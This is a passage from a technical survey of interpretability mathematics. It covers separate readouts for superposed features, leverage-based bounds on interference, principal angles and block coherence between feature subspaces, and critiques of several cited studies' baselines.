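A tied readout would fail when the columns of W have a mutual coherence of 0.9, but the features may still be easy to read using other directions. In this example, if we scale the directions to unit length, ten active features of value 1 would give an inactive feature a tied reading of about 9.

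The construction depends on w_i and v_i being long; both have length √10. Garg and colleagues also prove that limits on length restrict such arrangements. With writing directions of length 1, probes of length at most 1 and an error below 0.1, each probe must have a cosine of at least 0.9 with its own writing direction, and two different writing directions can have a cosine of at most about 0.55.

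An SAE reads a feature with an encoder vector and writes it with a decoder vector. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which vector is the feature's true direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature can have one vector for each role. Comparing only decoder vectors therefore leaves out how features are read. For example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) matches latents between SAEs of different sizes by the cosines of their decoder columns. Latents matched this way could still respond to different inputs, because their encoder vectors may differ.

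### Scaling each readout to its own feature

Dividing every probe by 1,000 divides the interference by 1,000 but makes no feature easier to read, because the signal shrinks by the same factor. Dividing each probe v_i by v_i·w_i, its response to its own feature, removes the effect of probe scale before overlaps are compared. The diagonal of VᵀW then contains only ones, and the off-diagonal entries give the interference per unit of signal.

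Without this step, the largest overlap can appear to fall below its lower limit, which is 1/2 for three directions in a plane. Borobia and colleagues show this with the three directions at 120°. They multiply the three vectors of the tied readout by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, which reduces the largest off-diagonal entry of VᵀW to 1/20. Scaling each readout back to a response of 1 restores the value of 1/2.

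When Borobia and colleagues minimised the squared overlaps in 36 runs without fixing the responses, the optimiser lowered them through the same loophole, by shrinking the readouts almost to zero. In 25 of the runs, at least one response was too small for them to rescale. When they fixed every response at 1 and let both V and W vary, 60 runs ended on average only 0.06% above the lowest possible mean square.

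In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) train SAEs in which each general latent has a small SAE of more specific latents attached. They penalize the entries of VᵀW that measure the overlap between the encoder vector of one general latent and the decoder vector of another. The penalty doesn't constrain the responses, but shrinking the encoder doesn't reduce it, because the reconstruction error forces the decoder to grow by the same factor and their product stays the same. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes the latents less redundant, as they intended, but found that it greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

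### The floor for separate readouts

Once every response is 1, the matrix M = VᵀW has trace n and rank at most d. The ordinary Welch bound follows from the same two facts about WᵀW, but M need not be symmetric, so the proof uses its singular values instead of eigenvalues. The trace is at most the sum of the singular values. At most d of them are nonzero, so their sum is at most √d times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ‖M‖_F. Therefore n² ≤ d‖M‖_F². Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives

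Σ_{i≠j} (v_i·w_j)² ≥ n(n − d)/d

Dividing by n(n − 1) gives a mean square of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), the same lower bound as for a tied readout. Separate readouts therefore cannot achieve a lower mean square than a tight frame with a tied readout, but they can bring the mean square of a less even arrangement closer to the bound.

The largest overlap is again at least the square root of the floor, which is 0.0205 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. Borobia and colleagues also give a version that allows inexact responses. If only one feature is active, at value 1, and all n readings must be within δ of their correct values whichever feature it is, then δ/(1 − δ) is at least the square root of the floor. At this size, δ must be at least about 0.02.

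Mathematicians had already proved similar bounds for dual frames, in which WVᵀ is the identity, so the n readings are enough to rebuild the activation vector. *Cross Frame Potential* (Aceska and Kaczanowski, 2022) gives one set of writing vectors for which several dual readouts attain the smallest possible maximum overlap, and another for which only one does. *A Land of Oblique Duality for Frames and Probabilistic Frames* (2026) extends the bounds to readouts that span a different subspace from the writing vectors. Borobia and colleagues' version requires no such relation between V and W, so it also applies to probes trained one at a time.

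### The best linear readout for a given dictionary

For a given W, the next question is how low the interference can be for each feature. Let S = WWᵀ and suppose that the directions span the whole space, so that S has an inverse. For any readout v, the squared overlaps with all n directions sum to vᵀSv. If v responds with 1 to feature i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (v·w_i)² ≤ (vᵀSv)(w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i) = (vᵀSv)h_i

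where h_i = w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i is the leverage of feature i (h without an index remains the activation vector). So vᵀSv is at least 1/h_i. The feature's own direction accounts for 1 of this, which leaves

Σ_{j≠i} (v·w_j)² ≥ 1/h_i − 1

Only v_i = S⁻¹w_i/h_i attains this minimum. The factor S⁻¹ makes the readout less sensitive to the parts of the space that many directions share. Borobia and colleagues trace the formula to a signal-processing method that Capon published in 1969 for making an array of sensors respond fully to one source while suppressing the others.

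Leverage ranges from 0 to 1. A leverage of 1 means that w_i is not a linear combination of the other directions, so the best readout has no interference. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.035, and the squared overlaps for a feature with that leverage sum to at least 27.4. Halving the leverage roughly doubles this minimum.

"Best" here means the lowest squared interference at a response of 1. Shi and colleagues instead compare readouts by total squared error, without fixing the response. They find that for a tight frame, the best separate readout reduces the tied readout's error by a factor of n/d. Since S⁻¹ = (d/n)I in this case, the separate readout is the tied one multiplied by d/n. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the total error falls by a factor of 28 because this scaling reduces the reading of a feature of value 1 to about 0.035 before interference.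 It reduces the interference by the same factor, so the ratio of interference to signal doesn't change.

### Leverage and the distance from the floor

The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions:

Σ_i h_i = Σ_i w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i = tr(S⁻¹ Σ_i w_iw_iᵀ) = tr(S⁻¹S) = d

Their average is therefore d/n for every dictionary, and only their spread can differ. The lowest mean-square interference that a dictionary allows, divided by the floor, is

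R = d(Σ_i 1/h_i − n) / (n(n − d))

Since the sum of the h_i is fixed, the sum of 1/h_i is smallest when they are all equal. R is then exactly 1. Otherwise, Borobia and colleagues give the excess as

Σ_i 1/h_i − n²/d = Σ_i (h_i − d/n)² / ((d/n)²h_i)

Under the best readout, the distance from the floor measures only how unevenly leverage is spread. Features with unusually low leverage add the most because h_i also appears in the denominator on the right-hand side. Borobia and colleagues found a larger excess over the floor than in random directions in all 40 trained matrices they examined.

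Small cases show how differently R and mutual coherence can behave.

| Directions | Leverages | Floor | Lowest mean square with separate readouts | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 120° in the plane | 2/3 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| e₁, e₁, e₂ | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| e₁, e₁, e₂, e₂ | 1/2 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pentagon with a large shared component, in three dimensions | 3/5 each | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

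In the second row, S has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so each copy of e₁ has leverage 1/2 and e₂ has leverage 1. The leftover squared overlaps are 1 for each copy of e₁ and 0 for e₂. They total 2, so the average over the six ordered pairs is 1/3, which is 4/3 of the floor.

The last row is a small version of Garg and colleagues' construction. The five directions of the pentagon each have a third coordinate of 3 added and are then scaled to unit length. The cosine between any two of them is 0.82 or 0.93, and a tied readout has a mean-square overlap of 0.77, 4.6 times the floor. The best separate readout reaches the floor exactly, because the shared component raises every leverage equally.

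### Duplicated features at the floor

Adding a second copy of e₂ to the directions e₁, e₁, e₂ lowers R from 4/3 to 1. The mean-square overlap stays at 1/3, and R falls only because the floor rises to 1/3. The change also makes the dictionary worse, because e₂ was perfectly readable before and now every feature has a duplicate.

Borobia and colleagues give the example of two copies of an orthonormal basis. Every leverage is 1/2, so R is exactly 1 in any number of dimensions, but no readout can tell a feature from its copy. An R of 1 therefore shows that interference is spread evenly over the features, but not that any of them can be identified.

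*Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) identifies a weakness of the mean-square bound, which is that it measures the set of vectors only as a whole, and evaluates subsets of a fixed size instead. This approach would quickly reveal the problem with two copies of a basis in 2,304 dimensions, because about two-thirds of random subsets of 100 directions contain at least one pair of copies. The Gram matrix of such a subset has an eigenvalue of zero.

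### A worst-case limit from low leverage

High and even leverage guarantees little, but low leverage does guarantee failure once enough features are active. Borobia and colleagues show that the other directions can reproduce w_i as a weighted sum whose squared weights total only h_i/(1 − h_i). Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side of the equation gives two equal sums, one that includes w_i and one that does not. If k is large enough, the first is an average of activation vectors from inputs with feature i on, and the second is an average from inputs with it off. No linear reading with a threshold can then be correct on all of these inputs, since it would have to put the same point on both sides of the threshold. For h_i ≤ 1/2, this happens at the latest when k reaches

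1 + √((n − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i))

At least one feature has a leverage no higher than the average, d/n. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the formula then gives 49.9, so no thresholded linear readout, tied or separate, can detect every set of up to 50 on/off features. The tied ReLU readout has the same limit, so choosing other reading vectors does not raise it.

The exact limit for a feature can be much lower, and for duplicates it is zero. Borobia and colleagues compute it by solving one linear program per feature. Each program took about a third of a second for 400 features in 200 dimensions, but the method becomes slow in wider layers.

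### Separating the directions from the readout

The mean-square interference of an actual readout, divided by the floor, is the product of two factors:

measured / floor = (lowest possible for W / floor) × (measured / lowest possible for W)

The first factor is R and depends only on the directions. The second is at least 1 and measures how far the actual readout is from the best one for those directions. Both can be computed without the full n × n matrix. Once every response is 1, the sum of squared overlaps is tr(VVᵀWWᵀ) − n, which uses only d × d matrices, and one d × d inverse gives all the leverages. Features with a response of zero must be left out and reported separately.

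Borobia and colleagues applied the split to small networks that compute 100 sparse features with 50 hidden neurons. They trained some networks to minimise the squared error and others the fourth power of the error.

| Training loss | Factor for the directions | Factor for the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 19.0 | 1.005 |
| Fourth power | 1.0006 | 1.025 |

The first group's combined ratio was about 19.1, compared with 1.03 for the second, and the excess came almost entirely from the directions. The first group's readout was slightly closer to the best one available than the second group's was. Borobia and colleagues attribute the uneven leverage to large differences in the lengths of the writing vectors, so the factor of 19 reflects those lengths as well as angles.

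If the ratio is computed with the best readout instead of the network's own, the second factor is 1 by construction, and the result doesn't show how the network reads its features. A second factor well above 1 isn't necessarily a flaw. When Borobia and colleagues froze random directions and trained only the readout, the second factor was about 1.9, but this readout did more than four times better on the loss used in training than the readout with the least interference. These networks apply a ReLU before the readout, and their loss does not measure linear interference.

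### Random directions under both readouts

The choice of readout also changes the random baseline. With a tied readout, the mean-square overlap of random directions is (n − 1)/(n − d) times the floor, or about twice the floor when n = 2d. With the best readout, the overlap of the same directions is almost exactly at the floor, because their leverages are nearly equal. For 2,048 random directions in 128 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues measured 1.066 times the floor with the tied readout and 1.001 times with the best one.

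The gap is largest at low load, where random directions cover the space much less evenly and S⁻¹ has more to correct. For 400 random directions in 200 dimensions, the best readout lowers the ratio from about 2 to 1.005. The random control therefore needs the same kind of readout as the network. A trained network of that size with a ratio of 1.5 under its own separate readout would look better than random directions with a tied readout, but it would have about 50% more interference than random directions with their best readout.

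## Measuring overlap between subspaces: principal angles and block coherence

So far every feature has had a single direction, but some features need a plane or a larger subspace. The best-known example is the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle in language models' activations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, recovered this circle from Llama-3.1-8B, building on work by Engels and others.

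Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A readout along the first axis gives 0.62 for both days, so telling them apart requires the second axis. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because rotating both by the same angle within the plane gives an equally good pair. The cosine between one axis and some other direction therefore means little by itself. A useful measure of overlap must depend only on the plane, as principal angles do.

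### Computing principal angles

Let A and B be two r-dimensional subspaces. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any unit vector in A and any unit vector in B. The second, θ₂, is the smallest such angle when both vectors must be perpendicular to the first pair. Repeating this gives r angles between 0° and 90°, in increasing order. If the subspaces have different dimensions, the number of angles equals the smaller dimension. Two lines have one principal angle, and its cosine is the absolute cosine used in the earlier sections.

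Björck and Golub published the standard procedure in 1973:

1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, and store the two bases as the columns of Q_A and Q_B.
2. Compute the r × r matrix M = Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Compute the singular values of M, which are the cosines of the principal angles.
4. Take the arccosines, after replacing any value that rounding has pushed above 1 with 1.
5. For small angles, compute the singular values of Q_B − Q_A M instead. These are the sines of the same angles.

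Step 3 works because every unit vector in A can be written as Q_A u and every unit vector in B as Q_B v, where u and v have length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is uᵀMv, and its maximum over u and v is the largest singular value of M. Choosing another orthonormal basis for A or B multiplies M by a rotation or reflection, which does not change its singular values.

Step 5 is necessary because the cosine hardly changes near 0°. The cosine rounds to 1 for angles below about 0.01° in 32-bit arithmetic and below about 3.6° in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The sine is nearly proportional to the angle in this range, so it still distinguishes small angles. The problem mostly arises when comparing two estimates of the same subspace, but converting the bases to 64-bit numbers first is safer in any case.

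The matrix M also describes the interference. If an activation is h = Q_A x + Q_B y, where the vectors x and y are the values of two features, then a tied reading of the first feature is

Q_Aᵀh = x + My

For single directions, M is one number, the cosine between them.

### Two planes in four dimensions

Let A be the plane spanned by the first two coordinate axes, e₁ and e₂, and let B be the plane spanned by cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₃ and e₄. The matrix M of inner products between the two bases has cos θ in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are cos θ and 0, so the principal angles are θ and 90°.

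With θ = 30°, the largest cosine is 0.866, but the largest entry of M depends on which bases we choose for the planes. Turning the basis of B by 45° within its plane changes the largest entry to 0.612, and turning the basis of A as well reduces it to 0.433. The planes, and therefore the singular values, are the same in all three cases.

### What each summary detects

There are four common ways to reduce the principal angles to one number:

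- The largest cosine is cos θ₁.
- The mean squared cosine, or projector overlap, is (1/r) Σ cos² θ_i. It equals ‖M‖_F²/r, so it needs no singular values.
- The chordal distance is √(Σ sin² θ_i).
- The Grassmann distance is √(Σ θ_i²), with the angles in radians.

The table compares them for four pairs of planes.

| Principal angles | Largest cosine | Mean squared cosine | Chordal distance | Grassmann distance |
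|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 30° and 90° | 0.87 | 0.375 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| 52.2° and 52.2° | 0.61 | 0.375 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 60° and 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.48 |

The largest cosine sets the worst-case interference, because a y of length 1 changes the reading of x by at most cos θ₁. The mean squared cosine is the average squared length of My when y has length 1 and a random direction within B. The second and third rows have the same mean squared cosine, but only the planes in the second row come within 30° of sharing a direction.

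The squared chordal distance is r(1 − the mean squared cosine), so the two measures give the same information. The Grassmann distance is the length of the shortest path that turns one subspace into the other. It can mislead about interference because large angles dominate the sum. By this measure, two planes that share a line (1.57) are further apart than two planes that come no closer than 60° (1.48). The mean angle has a similar weakness, since it is 60° for both the second and the fourth rows.

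The mean similarity between subspaces may also predict a model's errors better than the maximum. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) correlates the similarity of subspaces with a model's accuracy across 20 groups of topics in each of eight languages. Higher mean similarity went with lower accuracy in seven languages, with p-values below 0.05 in three. For maximum similarity, the correlation was negative in five languages, and the p-value was below 0.05 in none of the eight. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 groups per language and many correlations were tested.

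### The random baseline for subspaces

Each entry of M is the inner product of two unit vectors. If the subspaces are random, each entry's expected square is 1/d, as for single directions. The r² entries therefore have an expected sum of squares of r²/d, and dividing by r gives an expected mean squared cosine of r/d. If the subspaces have different dimensions, the larger dimension replaces r in this formula, as Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*.

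When r is much smaller than d, the entries of M behave like independent normal variables with variance 1/d. The largest singular value of M is then close to 2√(r/d) if r is fairly large. For r = 16 and d = 4,096, the mean squared cosine is about 0.004. The formula gives 0.125 for the largest cosine, slightly above the typical value of about 0.115, because it is a limit for large r.

Both values grow with r, so the angles between random subspaces shrink, and a measured angle means little without the random value for the same r and d. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained SAEs on the changes in Gemma-2-9B's activations caused by adapters, which are small sets of weights added to fine-tune a model. Prasanth K then compared the 256 leading decoder directions of these SAEs with those of SAEs trained on the original model, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The mean principal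 angle was 73.7°, and 66% of the angles were above 70°. Prasanth K took this as confirmation that the adapter's features occupy a substantially separate subspace.

The measured subspaces overlap slightly more than random subspaces of the same size, which have a mean angle of about 76.6° and about 75% of their angles above 70°. The same study reports that the closest match for an adapter direction among 16,384 original directions has an average cosine of 0.071. It gives the random value as about zero, but that is the average cosine for one random pair. The comparable baseline is the largest of 16,384 random cosines, which averages about 0.067.

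Exceeding the random baseline is not enough to show that two concepts are related, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Any two subspaces estimated from the same layer are likely to include some of these dominant directions. Several studies therefore use additional controls:

- *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) measures the mean cosine between the 8-dimensional subspaces that encode answers in two languages. It compares the result with random subspaces and with subspaces from independently trained models.
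- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares subspaces that distinguish languages with random ones and with the directions of highest variance, found without using language labels.
- Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, study seven categories of unsafe content in the text encoders of image generators. Their controls are unrelated harmless categories and groups of dog breeds, which should have much in common.

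Park and colleagues found that the unsafe categories overlapped about as little as the unrelated harmless categories and less than the dog breeds, which is evidence against a single "unsafe" subspace.

### Bases, means and the choice of dimension

If the columns of the two bases are not orthonormal, the singular values of their product are not the cosines of the principal angles. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) span the whole plane, but comparing this basis with itself without orthonormalising it gives singular values of 1.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 1. A value clearly above 1 reveals the mistake, but a value that is too low is easy to miss. QR decomposition or singular value decomposition produces an orthonormal basis. If some columns are almost linearly dependent, it is best to drop the directions with tiny singular values, since they mostly reflect noise.

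A second problem arises if the activations have a mean far from zero. The leading singular vector of the raw activations then points roughly along this mean for every concept. Any two concept subspaces share that direction, which makes their largest cosine close to 1 and their mean squared cosine at least about 1/r. For r = 8 in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.125, or 64 times the expected value for random subspaces.

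Subtracting the mean of all activations removes the common direction but keeps each concept's offset from the average. Subtracting each concept's own mean also removes that offset, leaving only the variation within the concept. Which to use depends on whether the offset is part of the feature. Taking differences between pairs of activations also cancels the common mean. Park and colleagues define their subspaces by the singular vectors of raw embeddings, so a common mean could affect all of them. Their comparison between groups is less vulnerable to this than a comparison with random subspaces, because the harmless groups would share the same mean.

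The measured overlap can change with the subspace dimension r even if the data stay the same. Suppose two concepts share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their mean squared cosine is 1/r, so it falls from 1 to 0.0625 as r grows from 1 to 16, while the largest cosine remains 1. When 2r > d, two r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space must intersect in at least 2r − d dimensions, whatever they represent. Plotting all the cosines for several values of r, next to those for random subspaces, avoids dependence on a single choice of r.

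The data also limit r. *Beyond Accuracy* builds one of its language subspaces from the mean activations of eleven languages. After centring, eleven points span at most ten dimensions, so any further directions would be arbitrary. For larger subspaces, it uses the differences between translations of each problem.

Even below this limit, directions estimated from few examples are unreliable. Park and colleagues estimated each category's subspace twice, from separate samples of its terms. The angles between the two estimates were large for small samples and shrank as the samples grew. A large angle between two concepts is therefore evidence of separation only if it clearly exceeds the angle between two estimates of the same concept.

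### Cyclic concepts in Llama

Feucht and colleagues used principal angles to test whether Llama-3.1-8B handles months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums in the same subspace. Their prompts included "what month is six months after August?" For each task, they trained a search method to find a subspace that causally affects the answer. Copying the part of the activation in this subspace from one prompt to another should change the answer accordingly. After layer 18, the subspaces for the answer had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. Copying within them produced the predicted answer in 85% to 98% of test cases.

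They then averaged the principal-angle cosines between the subspaces of different tasks. Their baseline was 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which have a mean cosine of about 0.05 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The overlap between the answer subspaces rose far above this baseline in layers 16 to 20. The 8-dimensional subspaces strictly need their own baseline, but it is nearly the same, at about 0.04.

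A more serious concern is that the search started within the principal components that explained at least 90% of the variance. If 100 components reached that threshold and all tasks shared them, random 16-dimensional subspaces within those components would have a mean squared cosine of 0.16 instead of 0.004. Some of the measured overlap could therefore come from starting the search in those components. Random subspaces drawn from the same components would be a stricter control.

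The stronger evidence for a shared subspace comes from copying activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month prompts into addition prompts, within the combined subspace of both tasks, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases. For "six months after August", the predicted sum is 14, because August is the eighth month. The 60% figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

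Feucht and colleagues also compared individual neurons with the answer subspace for sums. The vector that a neuron writes to the activations spans a line, so it has one principal angle with the subspace. For 28 neurons in layer 18, the cosine of this angle was above 0.4, compared with about 0.06 for a random vector. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%.

The model does this calculation in a different subspace from the circle of weekdays. At the position where the model answers, the circle became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer had emerged at layer 18. So one concept can have several subspaces in the same model, and an overlap measured for one may not hold for another.

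### Language and concept subspaces

Bafna and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions that distinguish languages and those that distinguish meanings. They trained small text encoders with four layers on up to 100 languages. Differences between translations of the same text defined the language subspace, and differences between texts in the same language defined the concept subspace. From each set they kept the fewest directions that captured 20% of the energy, or the total squared length. Their score corrects the mean squared cosine for chance:

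score = (mean squared cosine − m/d) / (1 − m/d)

where m is the larger of the two dimensions. Random subspaces score about 0, and subspaces of which one contains the other score 1.

The overlap was generally high, including in the models that coped well with more languages. In contrast, Bafna and colleagues' proof that a multilingual space needs few extra dimensions uses an arrangement that keeps languages and concepts in perpendicular subspaces. That arrangement needs only 30 extra dimensions for 7,000 languages. The trained encoders used far more. In the one setting where Bafna and colleagues examined this, the effective dimension of the language subspace rose to half of the available dimensions.

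A 20% cut-off keeps only the strongest directions, so the overlap could arise because a few dominant directions of the embedding space appear in both sets of differences. The overlap therefore does not yet show that the encoders confuse language with meaning. Repeating the measurement at other cut-offs, with random subspaces drawn from the dominant directions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

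### Number and proportion in vision networks

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, ran vision networks on 18,000 images of black and white dots. They estimated one subspace for the total number of dots and another for the proportion of white dots, and compared untrained networks with networks trained on photographs. Training increased the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces in all 12 architectures, six of which are in the table.

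| Network | Angle before training | Angle after training | Largest cosine after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° | 31.6° | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4° | 24.9° | 0.91 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4° | 11.7° | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.8° | 20.6° | 0.94 |
| UniCL Swin-T | 18.1° | 18.8° | 0.95 |
| PoolFormer-S24 | 1.7° | 39.8° | 0.77 |

Comparison with the untrained network shows the effect of training, but not whether the trained subspaces are separate. The smallest principal angle between two random planes in ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions would typically be at least about 88°. In several trained networks, the subspaces for the two quantities still nearly share a direction. The study therefore supports the claim that training separates the subspaces, but the separation is far from complete.

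Cho and colleagues also changed the angle directly, by up to 15° in either direction, while leaving the spread of the responses almost unchanged. This had little effect on how accurately newly trained linear decoders could read the two quantities. As with single directions, a separate readout can compensate for overlap. But when they removed one quantity's subspace and read the other with a fixed decoder, a larger angle reduced the damage.

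Removing a subspace deletes a fraction cos² θ₁ of the squared length of the closest direction in the other subspace, which is 82% at 24.9°. In the original ResNet-50, removing the proportion subspace increased the error in the number of dots by 6.4 before training and by 1.2 after it. Principal angles therefore matter more for editing or deleting one feature without harming another than for reading a feature.

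### Block coherence and recovery

With many subspaces, the counterpart of mutual coherence is block coherence, the largest principal-angle cosine between any two of them. Let Q_i be an orthonormal basis of subspace i. Block coherence is then

c = max_{i≠j} σ_max(Q_iᵀQ_j)

where σ_max is the largest singular value. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, divide this by the dimension r and write μ_B = c/r. Two planes that share a line have c = 1 but μ_B = 0.5, so a low published value may only reflect the division. Their definition also allows bases that are not orthonormal. They then need a second number, sub-coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two columns of the same block. It is zero for orthonormal bases.

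Eldar and colleagues extend the recovery theorems for single directions to signals in which k whole blocks are active. One of their algorithms is a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that picks whole subspaces, each time the one that contains the longest projection of the unexplained part of h. The other is a version of basis pursuit that minimises the sum of block lengths, where the length of a block is the ordinary length of its vector of values. For orthonormal bases, both recover every set of k active subspaces if

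k < (1 + 1/c)/2

This is the classical rule for single directions, with c in place of μ. The argument for orthogonal matching pursuit also works for blocks if we compare the lengths of the blocks' readings instead of the absolute values of single readings.

Block coherence also limits how many short descriptions one vector can have. Suppose we divide two orthonormal bases of the whole space into blocks of r directions, and let c be the largest principal-angle cosine between a block of one basis and a block of the other. If a vector is a sum over a blocks of the first basis and also over b blocks of the second, Eldar and colleagues prove that

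√(ab) ≥ 1/c

With c = 0.1, a vector that needs only two blocks in one basis needs at least 50 in the other.

### The Welch bound for subspaces

The derivation of the Welch bound for directions carries over if we replace each direction with the projection matrix P_i = Q_iQ_iᵀ. For N subspaces of dimension r:

1. Each P_i has trace r, so the sum S = Σ P_i has trace Nr.
2. S is a d × d matrix, so its squared eigenvalues sum to at least (Nr)²/d.
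3. This sum equals ‖S‖_F² = Σ_{i,j} tr(P_iP_j). The terms with i = j contribute Nr, which leaves at least Nr(Nr − d)/d for pairs of different subspaces.
4. For two different subspaces, tr(P_iP_j) is the sum of their squared principal-angle cosines. Dividing by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs and by the r angles of each pair gives the average squared cosine.

The largest squared cosine is at least as large as the average, so

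c² ≥ (Nr − d) / (d(N − 1))

For r = 1 this is the ordinary Welch bound. For any r, the subspaces meet the bound only if they cover the space evenly, so that S is a multiple of the identity, and are equi-isoclinic, meaning that every principal angle between every pair is the same. No such subspaces exist for some choices of N, r and d.

Step 3 also provides a fast way to compute the average for a real set of subspaces:

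average squared cosine = (‖S‖_F² − Nr) / (N(N − 1)r)

This needs only one d × d matrix. The maximum requires the largest singular value of every r × r block Q_iᵀQ_j. For 32,768 planes there are about 537 million such blocks, which a program can process in batches, as it can with the cosines between single directions.

### Planes compared with single directions

Grouping 65,536 directions into 32,768 planes in 2,304 dimensions gives

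c ≥ √((65,536 − 2,304) / (2,304 × 32,767)) = 0.029

The recovery rule can therefore guarantee recovery of at most 17 active planes, which contain 34 dimensions. For the same number of ungrouped directions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.0205, which limits the guarantee to 24 active directions. So the best possible guarantee covers about 40% more active dimensions when the directions are grouped into planes.

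An example with two planes shows where the gain comes from. Each entry of their matrix Q_iᵀQ_j is 0.0205 or −0.0205, with signs that make the columns perpendicular, so both singular values are 0.029. If we treat the columns as unrelated directions, two active ones of value 1 can add up to an interference of 0.041 in a single reading. If we treat them as a plane, the same two values form a vector of length √2 and the interference has length 0.041, which is 0.029 relative to the signal's length. The plane figure is lower because the rule for planes combines the two overlaps by length, instead of adding them as if each value were a separate signal.

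The same effect is larger for subspaces of higher dimension. When Nr is much larger than d, the bound on c is close to √(r/d), so the rule can guarantee at most about ½√(d/r) active subspaces. Multiplying by r gives ½√(dr) active dimensions, which grows with the square root of r.

The improvement depends on knowing in advance which directions belong together. The algorithm then has far fewer possibilities to distinguish, because there are about 2^207 ways to choose 17 planes out of 32,768, compared with about 2^416 ways to choose 34 directions out of 65,536. If features in the same group often activate separately, the guarantee still holds, but each feature that activates alone counts as a whole plane, and the limit of 17 is worse than 24.

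Among 32,768 random planes in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine is again well above the bound. It is typically about 0.14, nearly five times the lowest possible value, so the rule guarantees recovery of only four active planes. The average squared cosine, r/d = 0.00087, is just 3.6% above the floor of 0.00084, the same gap as for single directions at this load.

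## Measurements on network weights

Overlap can also be measured directly on a network's weights, without training an SAE first, if some of the weights can stand for feature directions. There are three usual candidates:

- **Toy models.** The columns of W are feature directions by construction, because the experimenter chooses the features.
- **The output layer of a language model.** This matrix holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's score. Treating each token as a feature provides a known list of tens of thousands of features, although it leaves out more abstract concepts. These are readout vectors, so their overlaps equal the interference only if the network also writes each token along the vector that reads it.
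- **The output matrix of an MLP**, the block of neurons in each transformer layer. Each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the activations. It is a feature direction only if the neuron carries a single feature, which is an assumption that polysemantic neurons violate. Of the 40 trained matrices that Borobia and colleagues compared with random directions, 16 are of this kind.

### Feature capacity in toy models

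The feature dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, given earlier for unit-length directions, measures how much of the space a feature has to itself. A separate group led by Scherlis also introduced this score in 2022, under the name feature capacity. For columns of any length it is

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues wrote it differently, but Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are equal.

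A short proof that the capacities add up to at most d uses the fact that leverage is an upper bound on this score, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, point out. Let S = WWᵀ, and suppose that the columns span the space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖w_i‖⁴ = (w_i·w_i)² ≤ (w_iᵀSw_i)(w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i) = h_i Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

Dividing by the sum gives C_i ≤ h_i. The leverages h_i add up to d, so the capacities C_i add up to at most d. They reach d only if every w_i is an eigenvector of S. Columns with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, so the features split into separate blocks, each a tight frame for the subspace it spans.

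The toy models of Elhage and colleagues often settled into such blocks. For unit-length directions, their capacities are as follows.

| Block | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps, including the direction itself | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

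In each case the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of directions. Shi and colleagues caution that the shapes depend on the model. The toy model of Scherlis and others, which has a quadratic objective, tends to form one large block where the ReLU model forms several small ones.

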